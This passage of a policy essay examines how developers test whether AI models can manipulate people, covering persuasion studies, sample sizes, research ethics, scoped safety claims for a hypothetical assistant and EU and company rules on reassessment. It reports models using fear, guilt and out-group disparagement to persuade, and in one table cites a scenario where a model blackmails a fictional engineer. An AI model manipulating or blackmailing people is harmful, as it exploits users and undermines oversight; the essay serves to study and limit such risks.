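| Switched sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Signed a petition, or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |

*The 95% interval includes 1, so the model may have had no effect.

The model changed participants' opinions more than what they did with their money. Much of the reason it looks far more dangerous in finance than in health is the flashcards it was compared with. In finance, among people who already leaned in the intended direction, the flashcards strengthened the preferences of 17% and the model strengthened those of 49%. In health, where participants took the flashcards for reviews by other users, the figures were 58% for the flashcards and 59% for the model. The model's odds ratio was therefore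 close to 1 in health and almost 5 in finance, even though it strengthened a larger share of preferences in health. A developer who sets a threshold in odds ratios should also fix the comparison material, because less persuasive flashcards would make the same model look more manipulative.

Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. On public policy, they appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, but it was about equally effective either way. With the instructions, it strengthened more preferences in finance and got more people to switch supplements in health. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

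These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting, rather than cause the resistance by doing so. The counts are also rough because another language model made them. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set that the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Still, a developer can't conclude that a model is unable to manipulate people just because it rarely uses recognisable tactics.

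Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The Gemini 3 Pro safety report relied only on British participants, but Google offers the model in many other countries.

Participants could not leave the browser window during the study, because a search would have revealed that the charities did not exist. This restriction may have exaggerated the model's influence, since real users can look things up or ask a friend.

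### Results for later models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarises the next manipulation test in one sentence. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The threshold must therefore be above 3.6, but neither the card nor the earlier report gives its value in the text. Akbulut and colleagues later published an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. Without the threshold's value, outsiders can't tell whether that result would have triggered the alert if the original assessment had included finance.

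The same card lists six places where people can use Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the Gemini app, the programming interface that lets other companies build on the model, and Antigravity, Google's coding product for AI agents. The model can do very different things in each, but one manipulation result has to cover them all.

Google DeepMind has also cleared some models by comparing them with other models. In August 2026, its *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) concluded that three speech models were unlikely to reach any critical level because they had no relevant new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This reasoning is reasonable for products that translate and transcribe speech. It would be much less convincing for a spoken companion, since the published studies on people used only text.

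Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, and the results for the Gemini 3 series set no upper limit on how well the newer model can manipulate people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation, account enforcement and monitoring after launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess, alongside cyberattacks and weapons such as bioweapons.

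Akbulut and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2024 work on measuring persuasiveness and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. But some of the best evidence on how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models affect people comes from outside those companies.

### What a developer can still claim about one conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. In the experiments on political opinion, participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether the partner was human. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

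The 56 human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the shift in opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from Prolific | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
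| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

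Given these results, the developer of a comparable model can't claim that the model is unable to change opinions in a single conversation, or that it is less persuasive in text than a skilled human. Comparing models with champion debaters also understates the risk of misuse. A fraudster who can't hire a debater would otherwise rely on his own persuasiveness, and the models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points.

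The data only partly support the view that the models were persuading people with facts rather than manipulating them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the sense that the partner had lied. A model that can persuade with many true claims can probably do much the same with false ones. The developer would have to argue that the model won't, which is a claim about trustworthiness.

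The results still support some narrower claims, such as that the effect fades with time. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations disappeared within about five months. A developer could use this to argue that one chat is unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. That argument doesn't apply to a request for a password, which needs to work only once.

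These experiments neither support nor rule out the claim that a model cannot manipulate people into serious actions, so a developer making that claim would have to test it directly. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from moving one's savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may differ when more is at stake. A model that can change people's minds about public policy may still be unable to get an employee to break a security rule.

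When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut its effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, without any change to the model's weights. A narrower claim, that a model is no more persuasive than a champion debater, could therefore be true in a product that enforces short, slow messages but false in an ordinary chat app.

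### Which features the tests included

The next table compares these tests with the eight-week trial of covert persuasion and Anthropic's blackmail scenario. "No" means the published description doesn't mention the feature.

| Test | Who was the target | Memory | Persistent account | Outbound messaging | Agent access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | 610 people, including controls | No | No | No | No |
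| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people, including controls | No | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people, including controls | No | No | No | No |
| Velez and colleagues, eight-week trial | 3,160 people, including controls | Not tested separately | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, blackmail scenario | A fictional engineer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

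In the studies with real people, the model had almost none of the four features. It had three of them in one scenario, which involved no real person. None of these tests covered a product with all four, so a claim about such a product has to rest partly on argument.

King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google would next study how audio, video, images and agentic capabilities affect manipulation. This would close part of the gap, since agentic capabilities correspond to agent access. The announcement does not mention memory or messages that the model sends unprompted, though a study of agents could include both. Akbulut and colleagues suggest future work on highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people, for which memory would matter a great deal.

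### How many attempts a test needs

Testing every combination of features separately would take a very large number of attempts. Dassanayake and colleagues proposed a pass mark of 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, which requires 4,603 independent attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the developer needs about 6,640 in total to reach the same conclusion.

No published test comes close to this for a rare and serious action. If Gemini 3 Pro had failed to influence any of the 421 people who talked to it, that would have ruled out, with 99% confidence, only success rates above about 1.1%. Even the 3,396 people who met the manipulative version in the nine studies would be too few to rule out a success rate of one in a thousand. Those studies were meant to compare a model's effect on opinions with that of flashcards, and a few hundred people are enough for that because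 changes of opinion are common.

Testing each of the sixteen on/off combinations of the four features separately would take 16 × 4,603 = 73,648 attempts. The developer would then have 99% confidence in each result taken alone, but less than 99% confidence that all sixteen hold. The simplest correction raises the requirement to 7,375 attempts per combination, or 118,000 in total.

A developer can instead test the most permissive configuration first. As long as no feature makes it harder for the model to manipulate people, a pass there covers the other fifteen combinations and takes 4,603 attempts instead of 73,648. If the model fails, the developer can switch off one feature at a time to look for a narrower product that passes. Those four further tests bring the total to 23,015 attempts, less than a third of the full set.

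The difference in cost grows when each attempt takes weeks. At the $75 per person that Jain and colleagues paid for two weeks of chat history, 4,603 participants would cost about $345,000. Testing all eight combinations that include memory would cost about $2.8 million. Having each participant face ten attempts would save less than it seems, because one person's refusals are not independent of each other.

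The pass mark applies to the average success rate across everyone in the test. If one person in a hundred gives in 5% of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is 0.05%. The model passes, although it succeeds with the vulnerable group fifty times as often as the pass mark allows. To apply the same pass mark to that group, the developer would have to recruit 4,603 of its members.

### What researchers can ethically do to participants

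The most permissive configuration is the most informative to test and the hardest to justify testing on people. Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. In their own study, they invented the funds, supplements and charities, kept the sums small, and afterwards explained the deception to participants in a video and text, followed by a compulsory quiz.

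Ethical limits also restrict how hard researchers can push a model to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to simulated participants as well as real ones, partly because they could then prompt it to be more adversarial than was acceptable with people. When instructed to be manipulative, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones. The difference may come partly from the way simulated people talk. But fraudsters don't follow these ethical limits, so a test that does can underestimate how manipulative the model would be when they use it.

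Each feature added to a model makes a manipulation test harder to run ethically. If the model has memory, the test could involve a participant's real debts and quarrels. Unprompted messages would reach people at home, perhaps on a bad day, with no researcher present. An agent with email access might write to a participant's relatives, who never agreed to take part and whom the researchers may be unable to debrief.

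Larger samples also expose more people to harm. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the model would manipulate four or five people on average in a test with 4,603 attempts, and about 74 across sixteen such tests. This is another reason to test one wide configuration instead of all sixteen.

Researchers can reduce the harm to participants by replacing the dangerous action with a safe one that looks real, such as handing over the password to an empty account. But participants may guard a dummy password less carefully than their own, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can also let the model develop its strategy on simulated people and try only the best version on real ones, though a strategy that works on a simulated person may fail on a real one.

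Outsiders may also find it hard to check the results. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute. The transcripts often contain personal information, and somebody could use conversations labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model. A test with real memories and inboxes would produce even more sensitive transcripts, so a developer relying on such a test would probably have to let a few trusted reviewers examine them in private.

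## How to state the scope of an inability claim

A developer that has tested a model only in a chat window can make a sound inability claim if the claim covers only the conditions it tested. For example, suppose a developer tested a hypothetical assistant, Fern, without memory, outbound messages or email access. The developer could word its claim in three ways.

| Form | Wording | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
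|---|---|---|---|
| Weights claim | "This model cannot manipulate people in any realistic deployment." | Tests in the most permissive configuration, and reasons to expect the model to stay incapable when people modify it | Nobody can test every configuration, least of all those that don't exist yet |
| Configuration claim | "This model cannot manipulate people in the Fern app with these settings." | Tests with exactly those settings | It lapses when a setting changes, and offers no assurance that the settings will stay |
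| Enforced claim | "This model cannot manipulate people in the Fern app with these settings, and we can keep the settings in place." | The same tests, and evidence that the limits hold | Both the inability argument and the control argument have to hold for as long as the app runs |

Fern's tests can't support the weights claim, because they left out most of what a permissive configuration would contain.

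### Where scope enters the inability template

The most detailed published template for an inability argument concerns cyberattacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work down from a broad claim about risk to individual test results. They first define risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. For each one, they choose proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for the harm. Then they decide how to run the tests and what score would be too high.

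For Fern, the attacker could be the model itself, the method could be conversation, and the target could be a user of the app. The proxy task could be getting a study participant to give away the password to a dummy account that holds their payment for taking part.

Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones too. But which route is easiest depends on the product's features. It may be winning someone's trust if the model only has a chat window, or threatening to forward a private message if it also has email access. A developer that picks its risk models before deciding on the features could therefore test the wrong route.

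The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. "The tested app had no memory, but this one does" is a defeater for the assumption that the proxy task resembles real use. A scope condition rules out a defeater like this in advance, as long as someone makes sure the condition holds.

The template leaves the deployment open, but Goemans and colleagues say that an actual safety case should specify it, including whether the release is staged or global and whether outsiders get the weights or only access through the developer's servers. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes widespread deployment, with many users interacting with the system in an open-ended way. A manipulation claim for that setting would have to be close to a weights claim.

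### What a weights claim has to assume

Clymer and colleagues say one premise of an inability argument is that the model will remain incapable of the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window (the period in which the system operates), even as it learns or people modify it. Their example is a model that can't help to develop a biological weapon at release but works out missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A model could similarly get better at manipulating people if its developer kept training it on users' replies, which show what people respond to.

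They suggest two ways to support this premise. The developer can keep testing the model after release, but this helps only if the weights are secure, because otherwise the developer can't withdraw the model. Or the developer can forecast how capable the model could become and show that a comfortable margin would remain even then.

The premise is harder to support for manipulation than for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues expect thorough elicitation to include tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act as an agent, and further training. These cover much of what a cyberattack test needs, because testers can build a copy of the target computer and attack it as often as they like. But testers can't quickly fill a model's memory with things a real person has confided in it, so a manipulation test can have every feature switched on and still fall well short of the most permissive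 configuration.

### How makers of automated vehicles limit their claims

Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem, since no test programme can cover every road in every kind of weather. They limit their claims about a vehicle to its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives restrictions on place, time of day, environment and traffic as examples. According to *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an international standard, only a vehicle with the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain. A weights claim about an AI model is similarly unlimited in scope.

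In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins explains that a manufacturer must show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. A configuration claim covers only what happens inside the domain, while an enforced claim also needs the detection and the safe state.

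Regulators have since built this approach into international rules. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires manufacturers to describe the domain and write a safety case for the system's intended scope. Manufacturers must also monitor performance after deployment and fit vehicles with a device that records safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

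*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. It argues that insisting on first evaluating general models for every conceivable task would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice.

Hawkins's advice on vehicles also applies well here. He warns that if the description leaves out an important condition, the safety work may never cover it. He recommends starting with a coarse description that includes everything, then adding detail where it turns out to affect performance. For a chat assistant, it is easy to forget reply length, which mattered in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

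The other lesson is that expansion may require amending the safety case. Under a UN drafting proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a new area within the existing bounds might need no change to the domain, but an area with different traffic laws or driving behaviour would require an amendment. Launching Fern in India based on British tests would be the second kind of change, because participants in India responded very differently in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

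The comparison with cars is limited because a car can measure rain, but an app can't reliably tell whether its user lost a parent last week. A car is also usually safe once it stops at the roadside, whereas turning off a memory feature that was left on by mistake for a month doesn't undo the false beliefs it helped to create. An AI developer therefore has to rely more on preventing a breach than on recovering from one.

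### A model claim for Fern

Here is how Fern's developer could write its claim. All the details and results are invented.

> In the first 90 days after release, the model in the Fern app could not get more than 0.2% of its users to reveal a password, even if it tried with all of them. The claim expires after those 90 days. It covers the Fern 2.1 weights, held only by the developer and run with version 14 of the standing instructions. There are at most 20,000 users, all adults in Britain or the United States who write in English. They have accounts and chat in text, with at most 400 words per reply and 10,000 tokens per chat. The app has no memory across chats, sends no messages that the user did not ask for, and has no email, web access or other tools. The claim counts any user who reveals the password to a bank, email or work account, to the model or to anyone it names, by any method, including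 threats and honest arguments. It does not cover changes of opinion, payments, or people who use Fern to manipulate somebody else. In a study under the same conditions, a version of the model trained to manipulate spent 90 days trying to get passwords from 4,603 participants and failed with all of them. This puts its success rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence, so the limit of 0.2% leaves a safety margin of a factor of two. The claim is void if any of these conditions on the version, weights, users or features stops holding, if a user reveals a password after the model has asked for one, or if a new prompting method succeeds with simulated users more than 1.5 times as often as the best method from the study.

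With the cap of 20,000 users, the 0.2% limit is 40 people. Whether 40 is acceptable is a value judgement that also depends on the app's benefits. Goemans and colleagues leave that judgement out of their template, and they state their overall threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. Fern's figure avoids part of this problem because it covers one action that a study can count, but it provides little information about severe harm in general.

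Dassanayake and colleagues also include a time period in their example of a top-level claim, that a model has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying out its own weights. Fern's 90-day period matches the length of the study, so no user can have used the app for longer than the participants did. If the developer continues the study after release, the participants will still have used the app for longer than any user, and the developer can renew the claim with new evidence. But a 90-day study delays the release by at least 90 days, so a company in a hurry might prefer a 30-day study and a claim that expires after 30 days.

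The limit on chat length is needed because a chat that stays open for three months works much like memory. The students in the study by Jain and colleagues would have filled 10,000 tokens in about four days on average. Users can still paste in old chats, so participants in the test that supports the claim must have been free to do the same.

One revealed password voids the claim, even though 40 would be within the limit. The limit assumes that the model tries to get a password from everyone, but a released model that has learned to refuse should hardly ever try. If it still gets one, its success rate per attempt may be much higher than the study suggested.

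The safety margin is the least certain number in the claim, and no published method shows that a factor of two is enough. The margin has to cover better prompts, differences between participants and users, and any ability that elicitation failed to bring out. The developer also has to argue that the version trained to manipulate people is at least as good at it as Fern 2.1 could be. Clymer and colleagues regard this kind of training on examples as the best available way to bring out a hidden ability, but say researchers don't yet understand well when it works.

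### Checking the conditions in operation

As written, this is a configuration claim. It becomes an enforced claim once the developer can show that each condition holds while people use the app.

| Condition | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and standing instructions | The server compares a digital fingerprint of both with the approved one whenever it loads the model | Changes to other software, such as a filter on replies |
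| Only the developer holds the weights | Access logs, and alarms on large transfers out of the company's network | A copy that an insider makes slowly |
| Population | The sign-up page checks age and country and stops at 20,000 accounts | False ages and shared accounts |
| Expiry after 90 days | The app stops serving the model on that date unless a named person signs a renewal | A renewal that someone signs without reading the evidence |
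| Reply and chat length | The software cuts off anything longer | A user who continues the same chat in a new window |
| No memory | Every day, a test account tells Fern an invented fact in one chat and asks about it in the next | Memory that is switched on for only some users |
| No outbound messages | The server that runs the model has no access to email, text messages or notifications | A marketing email into which an employee pastes the model's words |
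| No tools | The software rejects any request to the model that includes a tool | Links in replies that the user opens |
| No revealed passwords | A classifier searches chats for requests for passwords, and staff read what it finds | A password that the user gives to a third party outside the app |
| No much better prompting method | Testers try newly published methods on simulated users every month | Methods that nobody publishes |

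Automated driving systems have a counterpart to the fingerprint. The European Commission defines a software identification number that represents the software relevant to their approval. An inspector who finds a different number knows that the approved software has changed. A product name such as "Fern" is much less useful for detecting changes, because a company can keep the name while changing the software behind it.

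The checks won't be perfect, so the developer also has to consider what happens when they fail. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, divide the argument for a system's safety into its behaviour within its defined operating context and its behaviour outside it. For Fern, let *x* be the share of users for whom a condition has failed, for instance because a bug gave them memory. If the model succeeds with 0.1% of the other users and with a share *s* of these, its overall success rate is

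(1 − *x*) × 0.1% + *x* × *s*.

If *s* is 5%, the overall rate stays within 0.2% as long as no more than about 2% of users, or 400 people, are outside the conditions. But the developer doesn't know *s*, because it hasn't tested Fern with memory. In the worst case, where *s* is 100%, the limit is about 0.1% of users, or 20 people. In either case, a control failure that reached the limit would use up the whole safety margin, leaving none for better prompts. A rough test of a wider configuration is therefore worthwhile even if the product will never offer it, because it shows how reliable the controls need to be.

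When a check fails, Fern's safe state is to go back to the approved settings or, if that isn't possible, to stop. Goemans and colleagues ask for two similar protocols, one for revising the safety case when circumstances change and one for taking the system offline in an emergency. They also note that developers' strong incentives not to shut a product down threaten both. Stopping the app automatically on the expiry date partly addresses this, because someone must then decide to keep it running and sign for that decision.

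### Scope as a design decision

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers write safety cases too late, which is also relevant to scope. They point out that safety management begins with scoping the system and its context, whereas Clymer and colleagues' focus on a deployment window separates release from earlier decisions that affect it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document serves only to approve a decision already made.

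Fern's developer should list the features that define the claim's scope before it runs the study. Otherwise it could test several configurations and limit the claim to one that passes. After a failed test, the developer can legitimately narrow the claim only if it restricts the product in the same way.

It also means that leaving out memory should be a recorded safety decision with a named owner. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, in which an organisation tracks the dangers it has to reduce. Fern's log might include the risk that the model could exploit a fear someone mentioned months ago, and give this as the reason the app has no memory. A product manager who later wants to add memory would then see why it was left out. Without the entry, she might assume that nobody had got round to building it.

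Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of turning parts of safety cases into hard standards, because these are rigid and a safety case should change as its authors learn more. Some rigidity is useful for scope conditions, though. The software that keeps memory off should not depend on anyone's judgement that day, even if the reasoning about why memory is dangerous should stay open to revision.

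Their paper's worked example covers weapons and deceptive models, not manipulation, and the paper has no data showing that lifelong safety cases prevent more harm than cases written at release. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that the approach works at all. Still, defining the scope early takes little effort and makes it harder for a developer to fool itself.

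### Who controls the configuration

A developer can make an enforced claim only where it controls how the model is used. It has that control in its own app, because it decides what goes into the prompt, where the replies go and which tools are available. Other companies may still reach the same model through its programming interface (API).

Suppose a debt adviser builds a service on Fern's model. The service's software stores notes on each client and adds them to every prompt, which gives the model a memory even if the API stores nothing. The software also gives the model outbound messaging by sending its replies as text messages every Friday. The model's developer receives a prompt and returns a reply. It can't easily tell whether the notes came from a database or from the client, and it doesn't see where the reply goes.

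The developer can forbid such uses in its terms of service, but Clymer and colleagues treat "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" as an assumption that a safety case has to justify, and the same applies to terms on memory and messaging. The developer can also inspect large customers and look for signs of a forbidden configuration, such as thousands of requests that all begin with a client file and contain no question from a person. If it finds a breach, it can cut off access, which it could not do if it had released the weights.

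These measures are much weaker than a switch in the developer's own software. An enforced claim for the API is therefore plausible for a handful of customers whose systems the developer has inspected, but not for thousands who sign up with a credit card. For the larger group, the developer needs evidence from a configuration at least as permissive as any these customers are likely to build.

The developer and its customers can also divide the safety argument between them. Habli and colleagues put the use of retrieved documents in the argument for a specific purpose, not in the argument for the general-purpose model. By the same logic, the debt adviser would have to justify its use of client notes. It could rely on the developer's results only if its service stayed within the conditions the developer tested, so the developer would have to publish those conditions in enough detail for a customer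 to check that its service meets them.

Once a developer publicly releases a model's weights, it no longer controls the configuration. Users can add memory, email access and their own instructions, and train the model further on examples of successful manipulation. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy and share it. They conclude that its safety case may need more foresight and a more future-proof risk analysis.

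Only the weights claim remains useful after this kind of release. A configuration claim would still be true of the tested settings, but it would cover few of the ways in which people use the model. An enforced claim would no longer apply, because the developer could not enforce limits on how people use their copies. The weights claim also becomes harder to support, since testing after release can reveal a problem but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The claim therefore has to rest on forecasting and a wide safety margin. That margin has to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy, so a 90-day expiry date like Fern's would be meaningless.

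An inability claim for open release also needs test results well short of the threshold. The AI Security Institute expects developers of more capable systems to add arguments about safeguards as results approach the threshold, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. A model that only just passes in the most permissive configuration might therefore be suitable for the developer's own app but a poor candidate for open release.

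## What laws and company policies treat as a change that needs reassessment

Fern's developer chose for itself which events would void its claim. Suppose it now wants to add memory to the app without changing the model's weights. Whether it must repeat its manipulation study depends on which laws and company policies apply and whether they count memory as a relevant change. Assume that Fern runs on one of the world's most advanced models and that its developer also sells it in the European Union.

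### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) sets out a way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine such companies began a year later.

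When a signatory to the Code releases a model, it must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines it as the risk that a model helps someone use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to bring about "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in a large population or among people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises conversations with several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

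This definition would cover a product that could defraud a million savers, but not a fraud against the woman with the savings alone.

The Code also lists affordances and other features that can be sources of risk, including access to tools, the model's degree of autonomy and its number of users. Memory, persistent accounts and outbound messaging are not listed, although the list is explicitly open to additions. A function for sending email would count as a tool. It is less clear whether memory fits any listed item, which matters because personalised targeting depends on knowing something about the person.

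A signatory must test its model as it expects people to use it, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. Expected uses include products the signatory is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar use of its own model. A developer that adds memory two months after a test would therefore need a good explanation for having tested without it. Since ChatGPT and Claude already have memory, the developer of a comparable assistant could hardly claim that the feature was unforeseeable.

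### Stating when the justification would fail

Measure 7.2 of the Code comes close to requiring scope conditions, because the Model Report must include the safety margin and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Another measure requires the developer to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. Fern's developer could meet much of this requirement by submitting its model claim and listing "the app gains memory" among the conditions that void it.

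However, the developer writes this list itself. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so an outsider may not be able to find out whether memory was on the list.

Measure 7.6 then requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

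- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or additional tools.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests or greatly improve the available methods.

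A new feature requires action only if it weakens the justification in the developer's report. A developer that had already tested the most permissive configuration could add memory without changing the report, but one that had tested the model only in a chat window could not easily do so. Reassessment can also be required when the product hasn't changed. For example, experiments showing that stored notes alter a model's answers might be enough to undermine a test done without memory.

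### Whether memory changes the model or only its integration

A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete the reassessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. If reassessment is required for any other reason, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of that reason. The Code doesn't settle which deadline applies to memory.

One reading is that adding memory changes the model. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and "model" refers to whichever versions are relevant. Giving Fern a tool for searching past chats would therefore create a new version, and the developer would have to finish the reassessment before launching it.

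The other reading is that memory changes only the product. This part of the Code applies to models, not AI systems, and Measure 7.6 lists changes in integration separately from changes in affordances. If Fern's software only adds stored notes to each prompt, the model has no new tool and still receives text as before. The developer could argue that it changed only an integration, and launch memory while the reassessment is still under way.

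Taken literally, the wording would make the reassessment deadline depend on how a feature is built. Claude's chat search is a tool that the model calls, so adding it would require a reassessment before launch. Adding notes that software inserts automatically might not require one before launch, even though the model can't choose to leave them out and they may influence it more.

For a developer's own product, the first reading seems stronger. The Code directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid testing before launch by inserting text instead of providing a tool. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that retrieved notes may change a model's capabilities, which would be more than a change in integration. But the second reading is plausible enough that a company that wanted to launch quickly could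 defend it.

Even the second reading may allow less time than it seems to. The ground covers integrations that "will change", so it can apply as soon as the developer decides to add memory, perhaps months before launch. A reasonable time could then run out before users see the feature. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but a repeat of Fern's study would take 90 days.

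The second reading fits better when another company adds the memory. If the debt adviser starts storing notes on its clients, Fern's developer has made no deliberate change and may not hear about it for weeks. The adviser would probably have no duties under this part of the Act, because storing notes uses no training compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

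Memory that fills up gradually, without anyone deliberately changing the product, is a problem for both readings. A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, which could catch this. But the signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have stayed the same, and it might well conclude that a fuller memory is not a new affordance.

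The developer also can't easily avoid the question by comparing the new Fern with the old one. The Code reduces some duties for models at least as safe as one already assessed. A model qualifies only if it has no known difference in affordances that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and memory may be such a difference.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Most companies' policies focus on the model's abilities. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. Under such a policy, a company repeats its tests when it thinks the model has become more capable. It may have no procedure for reassessing a model that stays the same while the product built on it changes.

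Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, from April 2026, the company assesses a new model against the framework's critical levels before releasing it outside Google. A later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind believes that this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company typically checks for such improvements after a further round of training, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks.

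Adding memory to the Gemini app needs no further training, so it would not prompt this check. The condition refers to new versions of the model, and a product team can add memory without making a new version, even if remembering a user is arguably a "meaningful new capability".

The framework does take deployment into account earlier. Google DeepMind considers affordances when it identifies risks, and its tests aim to cover the systems people will probably build with the model. If the company expects a memory feature, it should therefore try to include one in the first assessment. This approach does not cover a feature that nobody expected, or one that the testers knew about but could not reproduce in a study.

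After release, Google DeepMind may update its safety cases and assessments of remaining risk in response to incidents and other monitoring. But it writes a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. Some risks have a lower "tracked" level that also requires an assessment of remaining risk, but manipulation has no such level. A model that stays below the critical level for manipulation, as Gemini 3 Pro did, therefore has neither document for that risk.

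As a result, Google DeepMind has no safety case to revise when it relies on a finding that a model cannot manipulate people. This is a serious gap, because such a finding depends heavily on the test conditions. Google DeepMind could close much of the gap by treating a material change in affordances as it already treats a material gain in capability. It could also write a short safety case for each model that passes, stating which product features the result covers.

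A company that has signed the Code can't rely on its own framework alone. If a new feature materially undermined the company's justification, the company would have to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6, even if the model's general benchmark scores had not changed.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has the clearest rule on when new product features require reassessment, but the rule doesn't cover manipulation. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", can require a new assessment. The rule applies if the change makes existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. Adding memory to a model raises almost exactly the same question of whether earlier findings still apply.

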